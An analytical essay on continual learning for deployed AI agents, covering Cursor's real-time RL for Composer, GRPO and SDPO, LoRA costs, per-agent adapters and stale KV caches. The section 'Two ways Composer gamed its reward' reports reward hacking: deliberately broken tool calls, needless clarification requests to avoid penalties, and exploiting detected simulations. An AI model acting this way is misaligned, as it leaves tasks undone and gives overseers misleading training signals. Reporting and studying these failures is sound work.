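*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports a task on which context did not help at all. Qwen3-8B had to obey a set of complicated rules while another model, playing the user, tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adjusted its messages as Qwen3-8B improved. During learning, Qwen3-8B had only one attempt at each of the 100 scenarios.

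The defender kept to the rules 27.2% of the time without learning and 24.1% of the time with earlier examples in its context. Three training methods raised this to between 43.9% and 75.2%. The best was SDPO, which had failed on its own in the Apple study. The model had trained on some of these scenarios, but SDPO also reached 61.2% on scenarios it had not yet seen, compared with 28.3% with examples in context.

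The two studies are less contradictory than they look. An agent in a new codebase lacks facts, and a past attempt supplies them. The defender already had the rules but needed to apply them under pressure, and more examples apparently did not teach it to do that. SDPO also had more chance to work because the system stored each attempt and could reuse it in later updates. Still, this result comes from one small model on one unusual task, and Fallah and colleagues tested a system they had built themselves.

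A wider comparison suggests that the best method depends on how the world changes. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B:

- **A new kind of task.** The model learned to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best, learned finance quickly but lost almost all of the improvement after biology. Only a training method that held the model close to its earlier self finished all three at or above its starting score.
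- **Changed facts.** The model received 500 facts that had changed on Wikipedia, in each of three updates. GEPA learned the most new facts but got worse on facts that had stayed the same. The training method that had worked best on new tasks damaged the unchanged facts even more, while GRPO learned some of the changes without a matching loss.
- **Weak and noisy feedback.** The model predicted from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise. GRPO got worse, probably because shares often rise for reasons that have nothing to do with the report, so it rewarded bad predictions that happened to be right.

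Harrington and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt is not enough in most of these settings. I would not extend this to every use of text, because they did not test plain replay, the strongest text method in the studies above.

GEPA's forgetting also comes partly from the set-up, which carried a single set of instructions from one kind of task to the next. A harness could keep the finance instructions in a file and reload them for finance questions.

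### Does a deployed agent have to keep training?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many agents should never stop learning. Their argument applies when an agent can't behave perfectly and still receives some measure of its success after release. The world is too large for any training period to cover, and it keeps changing as the agent acts, outside conditions shift, people want different things, and unforeseen situations arise. An agent that ignores its feedback will therefore do worse than it could. They accept that some programs can stop learning, such as one that has completely solved draughts.

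Some commercial systems update the model itself. Cursor's code-completion system handles over 400 million requests a day, and it takes one and a half to two hours to release a model and collect the data for its next update. The system made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The taxi company Lyft used reinforcement learning to match drivers with passengers and earned over $30 million more a year.

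This is a good argument that an agent's behaviour should keep changing, but it doesn't show that the weights have to change. Behdin and colleagues define learning as a rule that turns an agent's history into a way of acting, and a fixed model with a growing set of notes fits that definition. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) likewise counts changes to the harness as continual learning, whereas older research considered only the model's parameters. Cursor and Lyft also have an unusual amount of feedback. They can learn from millions of small decisions with quick results, while an agent working for one person may finish a few dozen tasks a week.

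The reasons for relying on memory are mostly practical. Tablan and colleagues point out that every weight update requires training equipment and new safety tests, and risks making the model forget what it had learned. A person can also read a bad note and delete it, which is much harder to do with a bad habit stored in the weights.

But a model can't always use what it reads. Even with corrections, Mistral Large never solved 62 of the 84 bank tasks it had failed without notes, and examples did not teach Qwen3-8B to resist manipulation. In such cases, the operator needs either a better model or more training.

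Keeping successful past attempts in context is the best-supported choice for an agent starting work in an unfamiliar codebase or company. As the history outgrows the context window, the agent will have to rely more on notes, especially for facts that may change. Training makes most sense for a mistake that the agent keeps making despite clear instructions, if there is enough reliable feedback to correct it.

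## What does it cost to learn by changing the weights?

Producing attempts for a model to learn from, waiting for people to react and testing the result can each take more time or computation than updating the model's weights.

### One cycle at Cursor

Cursor's coding agent can run on Composer, a model the company trains itself. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains it on the reactions of its users. (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own behaviour.) Each cycle has five stages:

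1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor records billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, which are numbers for how well each response turned out.
3. A training program works out how to change all the weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint on test tasks, including its own CursorBench collection, to look for anything that has got worse.
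5. If the results are good, users get the new checkpoint.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough for all or nearly all of the data to be on-policy, meaning that it comes from the version of the model being updated.

### From a reward to new weights

Cursor has not published Composer's rewards, but Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example for Tab, the company's code-completion system. A suggestion that the user accepts earns 0.75, one that the user rejects earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

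0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a one-in-four chance of acceptance.

The training program then uses the model's recent outputs to estimate the gradient, which is how much the average reward would rise if each weight were increased slightly on its own. The update makes outputs with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. The estimate is valid only for outputs from the current version, because an updated model makes different suggestions and the old data doesn't include users' reactions to them. Each step of Tab's training therefore requires a new release and new reactions from users, which takes one and a half to two hours.

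When a program can grade the work, developers often use GRPO, the method from the Apple experiment that compares several attempts at the same task. If *r*ᵢ is the reward of attempt *i*, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (average reward of the group).

Suppose 2 of 16 attempts pass the tests, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. The average reward is 0.125, so the successful attempts have an advantage of 0.875 and the failed ones −0.125. The update makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones slightly less likely. The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company dropped this step because it magnifies trivial differences when all the attempts are equally correct.

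GRPO wastes a lot of information. It gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, even if a failed attempt contains forty sensible steps and one bad one. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Self-distillation, or SDPO, uses the content of the feedback as well as the verdict. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, illustrate it with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. The model's answer includes *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The training program now puts this feedback in the context and runs the same model over its original answer, without generating a new one. With the feedback in view, the model gives a much lower probability to the part of the answer that adds the last number, and about the same probability to the rest. The advantage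 of each token is

log (probability with the feedback / probability without it),

and training moves the model towards the probabilities it would have given with the feedback. The correction therefore applies mostly to the tokens that caused the mistake. If the only feedback is pass or fail, a successful attempt takes its place.

On a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. But on biology questions, GRPO was about three percentage points ahead after five hours of training, for both models Hübotter and colleagues tested. SDPO also depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback, and its advantage over GRPO was larger in larger models. This may partly explain why SDPO did so poorly on its own in the Apple experiment, which used a fairly small model.

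### The arithmetic of an update

In a forward pass, the model processes a token at a cost of about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Training adds a backward pass, in which the program works back through the layers from the final output. Each layer needs two more calculations as large as the first. One finds how a change in the layer's input would have affected the result, so that the layer before it can do the same, and the other finds how the layer's weights should change. The total is

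training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. One billion tokens of training therefore take

6 × 32 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak, this takes one chip 480,000 seconds, or about 130 hours. That costs about $330 at $2.50 an hour, the H100 price assumed earlier. SDPO adds a forward pass over each attempt, which increases the computation by roughly a third.

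Attention adds to the compute, significantly so in long sessions. If someone trains Llama 3.1 70B on sessions of 100,000 tokens, the average token has 50,000 others before it, so the attention term nearly equals the parameter term and the total compute almost doubles. But training processes a session's text only once, however many steps the agent took. The 100-step session described earlier, which ended with 180,000 tokens of context, counts as 180,000 training tokens. A billion tokens would cover about 5,600 such sessions.

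Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Most developers update weights with an optimiser called Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. A common arrangement needs 16 bytes per parameter:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, as the model uses it | 2 |
| Its gradient | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the weight | 4 |
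| Adam's two running averages | 8 |

Training needs this memory for every parameter, because any of them may change. A model with 1.04 trillion parameters therefore needs about 16.6 terabytes, the combined memory of 208 H100s, not counting intermediate results. The same model fits on 13 H100s when it only answers users and each weight takes one byte. Cursor trains with low-precision numbers on newer chips, so its requirements will differ, but training still takes far more memory than running the model.

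### What LoRA saves

LoRA narrows that gap by freezing the original weights. It adds two much thinner tables, *A* and *B*, beside each table of weights *W*, and the model computes with *W* + *BA*. The shorter dimension of *A* and *B* is called the rank. An 8,192 by 8,192 table holds 67 million weights, while a rank-32 adapter for it (*A* and *B* together) holds 524,000, or 0.8% as many.

Only the adapter needs gradients and running averages. If it is 1% of the model's size, memory falls from 16 bytes per parameter to about 2.2 (2 for the frozen weight and 0.16 for the adapter's share). An 8-billion-parameter model then takes about 17 GB instead of 128, and the trillion-parameter model fits on about 30 H100s instead of 208. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) reports an early test in which two stages of training needed four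 A100 chips with full updates and one chip with LoRA.

The saving in computation is much smaller. The program can skip the gradients of the frozen weights, but it must still work back through every layer to reach the adapters in the earlier ones. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) counts two large multiplications per layer where full training has three. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) gives the cost as

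4*N* + 6*N*_LoRA FLOP per token,

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *N*_LoRA the number in the adapter. With an adapter of 1%, the billion tokens would take about 90 chip-hours instead of 130.

Even this saving can disappear if the adapter learns more slowly. In the same experiments, a small Qwen model needed 56% more updates with a rank-8 adapter than with full training to reach the same level, and used only 5% less computation in total. With a rank-64 adapter, it needed 13% more updates and used 15% less computation. Each result comes from a single run. The adapter also makes the model slightly slower to use if it stays separate from the main weights. *DR-LoRA* (2026) calculates that a rank-32 adapter adds 3% to a forward pass in a mixture-of-experts model with a width of 2,048.

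Adapters seem to be large enough for reinforcement learning. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites results in which even the smallest adapters worked as well as updating all the weights, and suggests that this is because rewards contain so little information. A pass-or-fail reward provides a single bit after perhaps 100,000 tokens of work. Cursor nevertheless updates all of Composer's weights.

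### Producing the attempts

GRPO needs several attempts at each task, so developers usually produce them in simulation. Composer 2 learned most of its behaviour in simulation before any user saw it. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine, with the same tools as Cursor's product. Each of Cursor's clusters can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines and start more than 500 a second. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, who worked on the training, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a typical attempt involves about 50 model calls over five to ten minutes.

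With prefix caching, a rollout takes one forward pass per token, or a third of the arithmetic of training on it. If time followed arithmetic, rollouts would take up a quarter of each training step. Measurements give much larger shares:

| Source | Share of step time spent on rollouts |
|---|---|
| *TAILROLL* (2026) | 50–76% |
| *ROSE* (2026), on agents | Over 70% |
| Earlier measurements cited in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) | About 70%, 85% and over 90% |

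If rollouts take 70% of the total time, they take seven times as long as an estimate based on their arithmetic operations alone. In the billion-token example, they would need about 310 chip-hours on top of the 130 for the update.

This is partly because decoding is slow and partly because a few rollouts take far longer than the rest. *ROSE* found that three quarters of an agent's rollouts finished within the first 30% of the time, after which more and more chips were idle until the slowest rollout ended. In *TAILROLL*'s tests, the chips producing rollouts were idle 17–57% of the time. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that the two problems together waste 17–40% of the chip-hours in a training step.

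Cursor avoids much of the waiting by running both halves at once. The rollout chips keep producing attempts with the latest weights they have, while the training chips keep computing updates from the attempts that have arrived. Some attempts are therefore slightly out of date by the time the model learns from them. According to Dzhulgakov, this may reduce efficiency by a few per cent, whereas stopping one half to wait for the other leaves about half the chips unused.

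Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, thinks it is mostly a myth that rollouts need a lot of compute. He blames poorly optimised open-source software and says that a well-run system should need only one chip for rollouts for every three for training. The arithmetic gives the same ratio, and large batches can bring decoding closer to it. But the system must still read each session's own KV cache, however large the batch, so agents with long contexts will probably need noticeably more chips for rollouts than this ratio suggests.

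### Waiting and testing

Training on real users requires almost no extra compute for rollouts, because the company has to run those sessions anyway. But it has to wait for users to generate the data. Cassano says real-time reinforcement learning is still rather inefficient, since each update needs a lot of fresh data and the training chips are idle for a long time while it comes in.

In the earlier example, a cluster of 208 H100s, just large enough to hold the trillion-parameter model with Adam, would finish a billion tokens in less than 40 minutes. Reserving it for the whole five-hour cycle costs $2,600, almost eight times the price of the computation. Training on several billion tokens per cycle would keep the cluster busier, and a company can use the chips for other work between training runs. When few people are working, Cursor speeds up training with chips that normally serve customers.

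Testing is also expensive, because each evaluation run is a full agent session, just like a rollout. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the later Composer 2.5 cost an average of $0.44 per task in one independent set of coding tests. At that price, 1,000 tasks cost $440, more than computing the gradient for a billion tokens. But 1,000 tasks are too few to detect a small decline, because if the model solves 60% of them, chance alone moves the score by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. Reducing that variation to half a point takes about 9,600 tasks and $4,200. A company that releases almost five checkpoints a day can hardly test each one that thoroughly, so some small regressions will reach users.

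Deployment requires the fewest resources of any stage. A full copy of Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte, but a single update changes the weights so little that Cursor sends only the differences. According to the technical report, these compress to a few gigabytes, while Dzhulgakov puts them at about a twentieth of the full size, or roughly 50 GB. Sending them to a data centre on another continent usually takes less than a minute, and the servers there pause for about 30 seconds to load them.

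### Small gains from noisy reactions

Jackson and colleagues tested the result of this training on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error or the number of users. The improvements are also small compared with what simulated training achieved. Composer 2, which started from a different round of training on code and simulated tasks, scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5. In the interview, Dzhulgakov calls real-time training the cherry on top. Because nobody gives feedback on a bad model, real-time training can only improve one that is already good enough for people to use.

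Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the benefit was that users saw fewer unwanted suggestions, which is what the reward encourages.

User reactions are a noisy signal. Someone may delete a good edit because the plan has changed, or keep a bad one because they haven't read it. If users keep 80% of edits, Cursor would need about 4,000 edits from each version to confirm an improvement of 2.28%. Training is harder still, because it also has to identify which behaviour made the difference. Simulation helps because the model can make 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, and comparing them cancels out the task's difficulty, whereas a real user provides only one attempt. Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches to see any progress, even with on-policy data.

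Longer tasks will produce fewer user reactions per token. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for several hours before the user looks at the result. Each reaction will then be a clearer signal, because the user is judging a finished piece of work. But a billion tokens could contain 100,000 sessions of 10,000 tokens, each with its own reaction, or only about 5,600 sessions of 180,000. Cassano, whose team has been trying to shorten the cycle, expects to have to lengthen it again. Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which of several hundred steps deserves the credit or blame.

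Cursor has two partial solutions to that last problem, both so far in simulated training. When Composer 2 fills its context, it writes a summary and continues from there. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the work, so summaries that lose something important become less likely. Cursor found that this led to fewer errors than compaction with a separate prompt and used far fewer tokens. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added written feedback at the point of the mistake. For example, if the model calls a tool incorrectly, the training program inserts a hint about the available tools and uses the better output to teach the model, much as SDPO does.

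### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reinforcement learning increases whatever the reward measures, which may not be what the developers wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing the job properly. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases they found in Composer's live training.

In the first case, Composer learned to make broken tool calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example with an incorrect tool call, so these examples earned neither a positive nor a negative reward. If success earns 1 and failure −1, a real attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, whereas a broken call gave 0. Composer stopped doing this when Cursor began to count broken calls as failures.

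The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and a response that contained only a question had no edits to penalise, so Composer began to ask for clarification when an edit was risky. Asking is often right, but the reward never made it worse than editing, and the model edited less and less. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward.

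In both cases the model avoided a penalty by not really attempting the task. Tab's reward allows this by design, since showing nothing scores 0 and a bad suggestion scores −0.25. That is harmless for code completion, because the user keeps typing, but an agent that declines a task leaves it undone.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more of a risk with real users than in simulation, but also harder to get away with, because people who need something done will complain. Models also cheat in simulation. Cassano says that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks that earn a better reward there. Their argument about complaints has some merit, but complaints did not expose either of the two live cases, as far as the account shows. Users can only object to what they notice, so an agent that hides an error well enough for the edit to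 stay in the code would be rewarded for it.

Cursor has not disclosed whether Composer's reward includes how often users keep its edits or send dissatisfied messages. If it does, we should expect some improvement on these measures even if the code did not get better, which makes the test results weaker evidence of better code.

### Learning from one attempt at a time

Few operators have Cursor's billions of tokens, but CLaaS (Fallah et al.), which taught Qwen3-8B to keep to its rules under pressure, works with far less data. It ran on two H100s, using one to generate replies to the attacker while the other trained a rank-32 adapter.

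CLaaS stores each finished conversation with its reward in a buffer that holds up to 512 examples. Once the buffer has at least 32, the training chip picks 32 at random, computes an update and loads the new adapter into the running model. The examples stay in the buffer and can be reused in later updates until they are too old or newer ones replace them. GRPO works by comparing several attempts at the same scenario, but there was only one attempt at each, so Fallah and colleagues used SDPO and two methods that score each attempt separately, PPO and REINFORCE++.

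Reusing old examples means that the data are no longer on-policy. To correct for this, the training program compares how likely the current model is to produce each token with how likely the model was that actually produced it, and weights the example accordingly, within a limit. The correction works only up to a point:

| Updates for which an example stays in use | REINFORCE++ | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
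| 1 | 31.2% | 45.3% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 52.1% |
| 25 | 43.9% | 68.4% |
| 50 | Training collapsed | 75.2% |

The figures are the share of scenarios in which the model followed its rules at the end. Reuse helps when examples are scarce, and SDPO still works with older ones. But Cursor prefers fresh data, and Jackson and colleagues warn that old data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. These findings are fairly compatible, because Cursor has plenty of examples with unreliable rewards, while CLaaS had 100 scenarios, each with a program that checked the rules exactly. An assistant working for one person would have both few examples and unreliable rewards, and nobody has yet shown that this kind of training works under those conditions.

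An update took 5 to 10 seconds and a scenario took 30 to 60, so Fallah and colleagues describe the training as free in terms of time. But it requires a second H100, which costs $60 a day at the price used above and doubles the bill for running a small model. Updating once a night on a rented chip would be cheaper, but the agent wouldn't benefit until the next day.

### What the model forgets

Every update changes weights that the model also uses for other things. Fallah and colleagues divided their scenarios into five groups and measured how far performance on each earlier group had fallen from its peak by the end of training. The average loss was 4.2 percentage points with SDPO, 5.4 with PPO and 8.3 with REINFORCE++. The version that kept examples in its context lost 8.9, so storing memory as text does not prevent forgetting either. Its context was limited to 20,000 tokens, and the harness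 dropped the oldest examples to make room.

These losses were on earlier scenarios of the same kind. The experiment did not test whether the model also got worse at unrelated skills, such as arithmetic or French. The main experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues didn't test this either, as it measured only improvement within each environment. The wider evidence is mixed. Fallah and colleagues cite work by Yun Luo and others in which larger language models forgot more than smaller ones, which is a concern for anyone who wants to keep training a large model. They also cite work by Biderman and others in which LoRA reduced forgetting. Two more studies they cite suggest that reinforcement learning does less damage than other training because it changes relatively few weights and shifts the model's probabilities only slightly. The small differences that Cursor sends to its servers are consistent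 with this.

How much forgetting matters depends on what the model is for. Cassano compares the weights to a storage drive of limited size and says that Cursor wants to use all of it for software engineering in its own product. Cursor therefore loses nothing if Composer gets worse at writing poems. Forgetting matters more for a general assistant, because its developer would need tests for everything users might ask of it, which adds to the cost of every checkpoint.

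Developers can limit the damage by mixing old examples into the new training data or, as Cursor does, by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. They can also keep the previous checkpoint and return to it. This is especially simple with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing the adapter restores the old model exactly.

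## Could every agent have its own weights?

Cursor trains one model on the reactions of all its users, so a lesson from one programmer's work reaches everyone. The alternative is to give each agent its own weights and train them only on that agent's experience.

A shared model gets far more feedback than a private one, but it can't easily learn what is true for only one user. Suppose one company's database stores prices in cents and another's in dollars. Training a shared model to divide by 100 helps the first company and harms the second, unless the context shows whose database the model is reading. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about preferences, which is that different people may want different outputs for the same input. A private model could learn its own company's rule, but it might have only a few dozen tasks a week to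 learn from.

### What a shared batch saves

Batching saves money because all the sessions share each reading of the weights. Agents that each have a complete copy of their own can't do this. One copy of Composer 2 takes up 13 H100s, which together cost $780 a day, and a million agents running at once would need 13 million chips. Storing a copy on disk costs only about $80 a month.

LoRA adapters avoid most of this cost. A provider could merge each adapter into the base model's weights, which adds no work when the model runs. But one base model can merge with only one adapter at a time, as *CaraServe* (2024) points out, so *n* agents would again need *n* copies. Serving software therefore keeps the adapter separate and computes

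*y* = *Wx* + *BAx*

for each adapted table of weights *W*, where *x* is the list of numbers that represents a token. All the agents in a batch share the reading of *W*, and only the much smaller tables *A* and *B* differ between them.

### The size of an adapter

For each adapted table, *A* and *B* together contain

rank × (input width + output width)

parameters. In Llama 3.1 70B, every layer has three large tables, besides those for attention, that convert between the model's width of 8,192 and a larger width of 28,672. At rank 64, the adapter for one of them has 64 × (8,192 + 28,672), or about 2.4 million, parameters. Three tables in each of 80 layers make 566 million parameters, which take up 1.13 GB at two bytes each.

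A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of HBM. After loading the 140 GB of base weights, it would have room for about 440 of these adapters and nothing else. But an agent with 119,000 tokens of context also needs a 39 GB KV cache, so only 12 agents fit at a time, with or without adapters.

Adapters for mixture-of-experts models can be much larger, because every expert has its own tables. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, give these sizes at rank 64:

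| Model | Base weights | One adapter | Adapters in 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16 GB | 0.21 GB | 474 |
| Llama 3 70B | 140 GB | 1.05 GB | 95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 94 GB | 1.69 GB | 59 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 16 |

(The 1.05 GB is the 1.13 GB above in binary gigabytes.) Qwen has 128 experts in each layer, so its adapter is 29 times the size of the small Llama's, although the model itself is less than four times as large.

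Operators can shrink an adapter by choosing a lower rank or adapting fewer tables. *SPRInG* (2026) uses a rank-8 adapter of about 6.2 MB for each user, a thousandth the size of Qwen's. At the disk price assumed earlier, storing a million adapters would cost about $500 a month at the smaller size and $500,000 at the larger, or 50 cents per agent.

Memory on the chips is scarcer, and compressed attention shrinks the cache, so the adapter takes up a larger share of the memory each agent needs there. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs only 0.42 GB of cache for 119,000 tokens. A 1 GB adapter would take up more than twice as much memory as that cache.

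### Many adapters in one batch

Two systems from 2023, Punica and S-LoRA, made it practical to serve many adapters together. *ExpertWeave* (Shi, Sadri and colleagues, 2025) explains that Punica groups the tokens that use the same adapter and processes all the groups in a single operation on the chip. S-LoRA lets adapters and KV caches share one pool of memory, so neither needs a fixed allowance. *S-LoRA* (2023) reports that the system served 2,000 adapters at once. With few adapters, it handled up to four times as many requests as vLLM running a separate merged model for each. Throughput fell slightly as the number of adapters grew, but in most tests it stopped falling at around 100, probably because a batch holds a limited number of requests.

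Mixture-of-experts models took longer to support because tokens in a batch may need different experts as well as different adapters, and each expert requires four extra multiplications with long, thin matrices that chips process inefficiently. Robinson, Saupe and colleagues, in *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI*, describe how Amazon added this support to vLLM. In the first version, users waited ten times as long for the first token as with the base model, because the software recompiled part of itself for every new input length. Later fixes raised the output of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, from about 26 to 144 tokens per second with eight adapters loaded. Tuning for Amazon's own machines raised it to 171.

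In tests by Shi and colleagues, 20 adapters increased the delay of a 16-billion-parameter model by only 4–11%. Their adapters are retrained copies of a few experts, typically 5–15% of the total, rather than low-rank matrices.

With hundreds of adapters, the main problem is fitting them in memory. Chen and colleagues found that when only a small share of 256 adapters fitted on the chips, the slowest 5% of requests waited up to hundreds of seconds for their first token. Their system, InfiniLoRA, puts the adapters on separate chips, which compute *BAx* while the others compute *Wx*. With 512 adapters, it handled three times as many requests as S-LoRA on the same number of chips, within the same limits on delay. *LoRAForge* (2026) reports that compressing the adapters instead gives about 1.5 times the throughput.

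These tests are probably too favourable to a fleet of individually trained agents, because they assume that some adapters are far more popular than others. In the distribution Chen and colleagues used, the ten most popular of the 512 adapters receive about 60% of requests. A private adapter has one user, so a batch of 100 agents needs 100 different adapters and Punica's method has nothing to group. Adapters may also take up a growing share of the serving cost. According to *EpiLoRA* (2026), low-precision arithmetic has made base models cheaper to run but has hardly reduced the cost of serving adapters.

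Most agents in a fleet are waiting for a tool or a person at any moment. Loading a 1.13 GB adapter from the server's ordinary memory takes about 20 milliseconds, so a scheduler can fetch it when the agent resumes. *MinT* (2026) describes a service with a catalogue of a million adapter versions, of which only a small working set is in memory. That figure comes from a test of the catalogue, and *Macaron-V1* (2026) makes clear that the entries are not a million independently trained models.

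### Stale caches after an update

After a weight update, an agent's KV cache still contains keys and values computed with the old weights. The model can use the cache because its shape is unchanged, but the numbers differ from those the new weights would produce. The agent can either prefill its whole context again or continue with the stale cache and accept some error.

For Llama 3.1 70B with 119,000 tokens of context, a new prefill costs about 2.5 cents. This matters little if the agent updates once a night, when the provider might discard the cache anyway, but a great deal if it learns continuously. CLaaS can compute an update in 5 to 10 seconds, but this prefill takes nine seconds even on four H100s, so an agent that updated that often would spend most of its time reprocessing its context. Updating after every step would cancel the benefit of prefix caching.

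Cao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *CacheReforge*, measured what happens when an agent keeps the stale cache. They trained a rank-8 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B through 32 small updates and compared the old cache with a fresh one:

| Score | Before the updates | After, fresh cache | After, stale cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking variables through a text | 53.8% | 58.8% | 54.8% |
| HotpotQA | 7.1% | 16.4% | 7.0% |
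| 2WikiMQA | 9.1% | 12.8% | 8.7% |

The last two tasks are sets of questions that require several passages to answer. The stale cache erased most of the improvement on the first task and all of it on the other two. The model answered the questions poorly even with a fresh cache, so the exact figures may not carry over to a better model. After up to four updates, the stale cache changed the model's predictions on the questions very little.

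Larger updates can be less harmful than this suggests. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) tested whether new versions of four open models could find a value in 32,000 tokens of records using their predecessors' caches. The share of questions that the new version answered correctly with its own cache but incorrectly with the old one was 0.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 4% for GLM-5.3, 27% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 78% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

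With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reuse made the first token arrive two to five times sooner on three sets of questions with long texts. The score stayed the same on one set and fell by three and seven points on the other two.

One experiment by Tao and colleagues helps to explain why a stale cache can hide what an agent has learned. The untrained base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash normally repeats the question and scores zero. When given the trained version's cache for a 2,000-token text, it scored 91% with no change to its weights. The cache evidently carries some of the behaviour of the model that produced it, so an agent with new weights and an old cache may keep acting as it did before the update.

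Recomputing part of the cache may be enough. Cao and colleagues estimate which layers an update has affected most and refresh only those. Over 32 updates, this took 3.4 seconds instead of 50 and kept scores within 0.3 points of those with a fresh cache. But each update changed a single table in a middle layer, whereas a normal adapter changes tables throughout the model. They also cite Activated LoRA, which applies the adapter only to later tokens. The base model's cache of the earlier text therefore remains valid, but the adapter can't improve how the model reads that text.

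### A million daily updates

Suppose each of a million agents trains once a day on 600,000 new tokens. At 1,800 tokens per step, this is about 330 steps, or a little under three hours of work at the pace of the recorded coding agents. If the model has 32 billion active parameters, as Composer 2 does, the update for one agent takes

6 × 32 billion × 600,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the speed assumed earlier for a shared update, needs 288 seconds for one such update, so it can do 300 a day. The whole fleet therefore needs at most about 3,300 chips for the parameter arithmetic, which cost $200,000 a day, or 20 cents per agent. Training only an adapter takes about a third less arithmetic, but attention over long sessions adds some back.

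A million small jobs are harder to run at that speed than one large job. In a run that *Macaron-V1* cites, 64 H800 chips trained an adapter for a model of almost exactly this size. At the assumed speed, the same number of chips would finish one agent's update in 4.5 seconds and then have to load the next agent's adapter and training state. *tLoRA* (2026) describes a way to train several adapters together on one copy of the base model. *Miles v0.1* (2026) can mix examples for different adapters in the same batch, though this feature is still experimental.

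The number of chips grows quickly if an agent needs more than one pass over its own experience:

| How each agent learns | Chips for a million agents |
|---|---|
| One pass over the day's tokens | 3,300 |
| Ten passes over the same tokens | 33,000 |
| 16 attempts at every task, gradient only | 53,000 |
| 16 attempts, including the rollouts | 178,000 |

The last row comes to almost $11 a day per agent, assuming that rollouts take 70% of total time, as in the training systems measured above. GRPO needs repeated attempts like these. Methods that learn from a single attempt are near the top of the table, but there is much less evidence that they work.

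### Testing a million models

Cursor can test each new checkpoint before release because there is only one. A test of 1,000 tasks costs $440 for Composer 2.5. At that price, testing each of a million agents once a day would cost $440 million a day, 2,200 times the cost of computing the gradients.

Testing each agent on ten tasks would cost $4.4 million and detect only a complete collapse in performance. If an agent normally solves 60% of its tasks, chance alone moves its score on ten tasks by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

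Testing a random sample lets the provider estimate how many agents in the fleet are faulty, but not identify which ones. If 3,000 randomly chosen agents show no serious fault, the provider can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand across the fleet has one. In a fleet of a million, that could still leave up to 1,000 unidentified faulty agents.

Faults are also harder to notice after release. Cursor could see Composer's editing rate fall because it had data from all its users. An agent that does 30 tasks a week produces too little data to distinguish such a decline from an unusual week. Standard tests may miss the problem too, since the agent has changed in response to one user's work and may fail only on that work.

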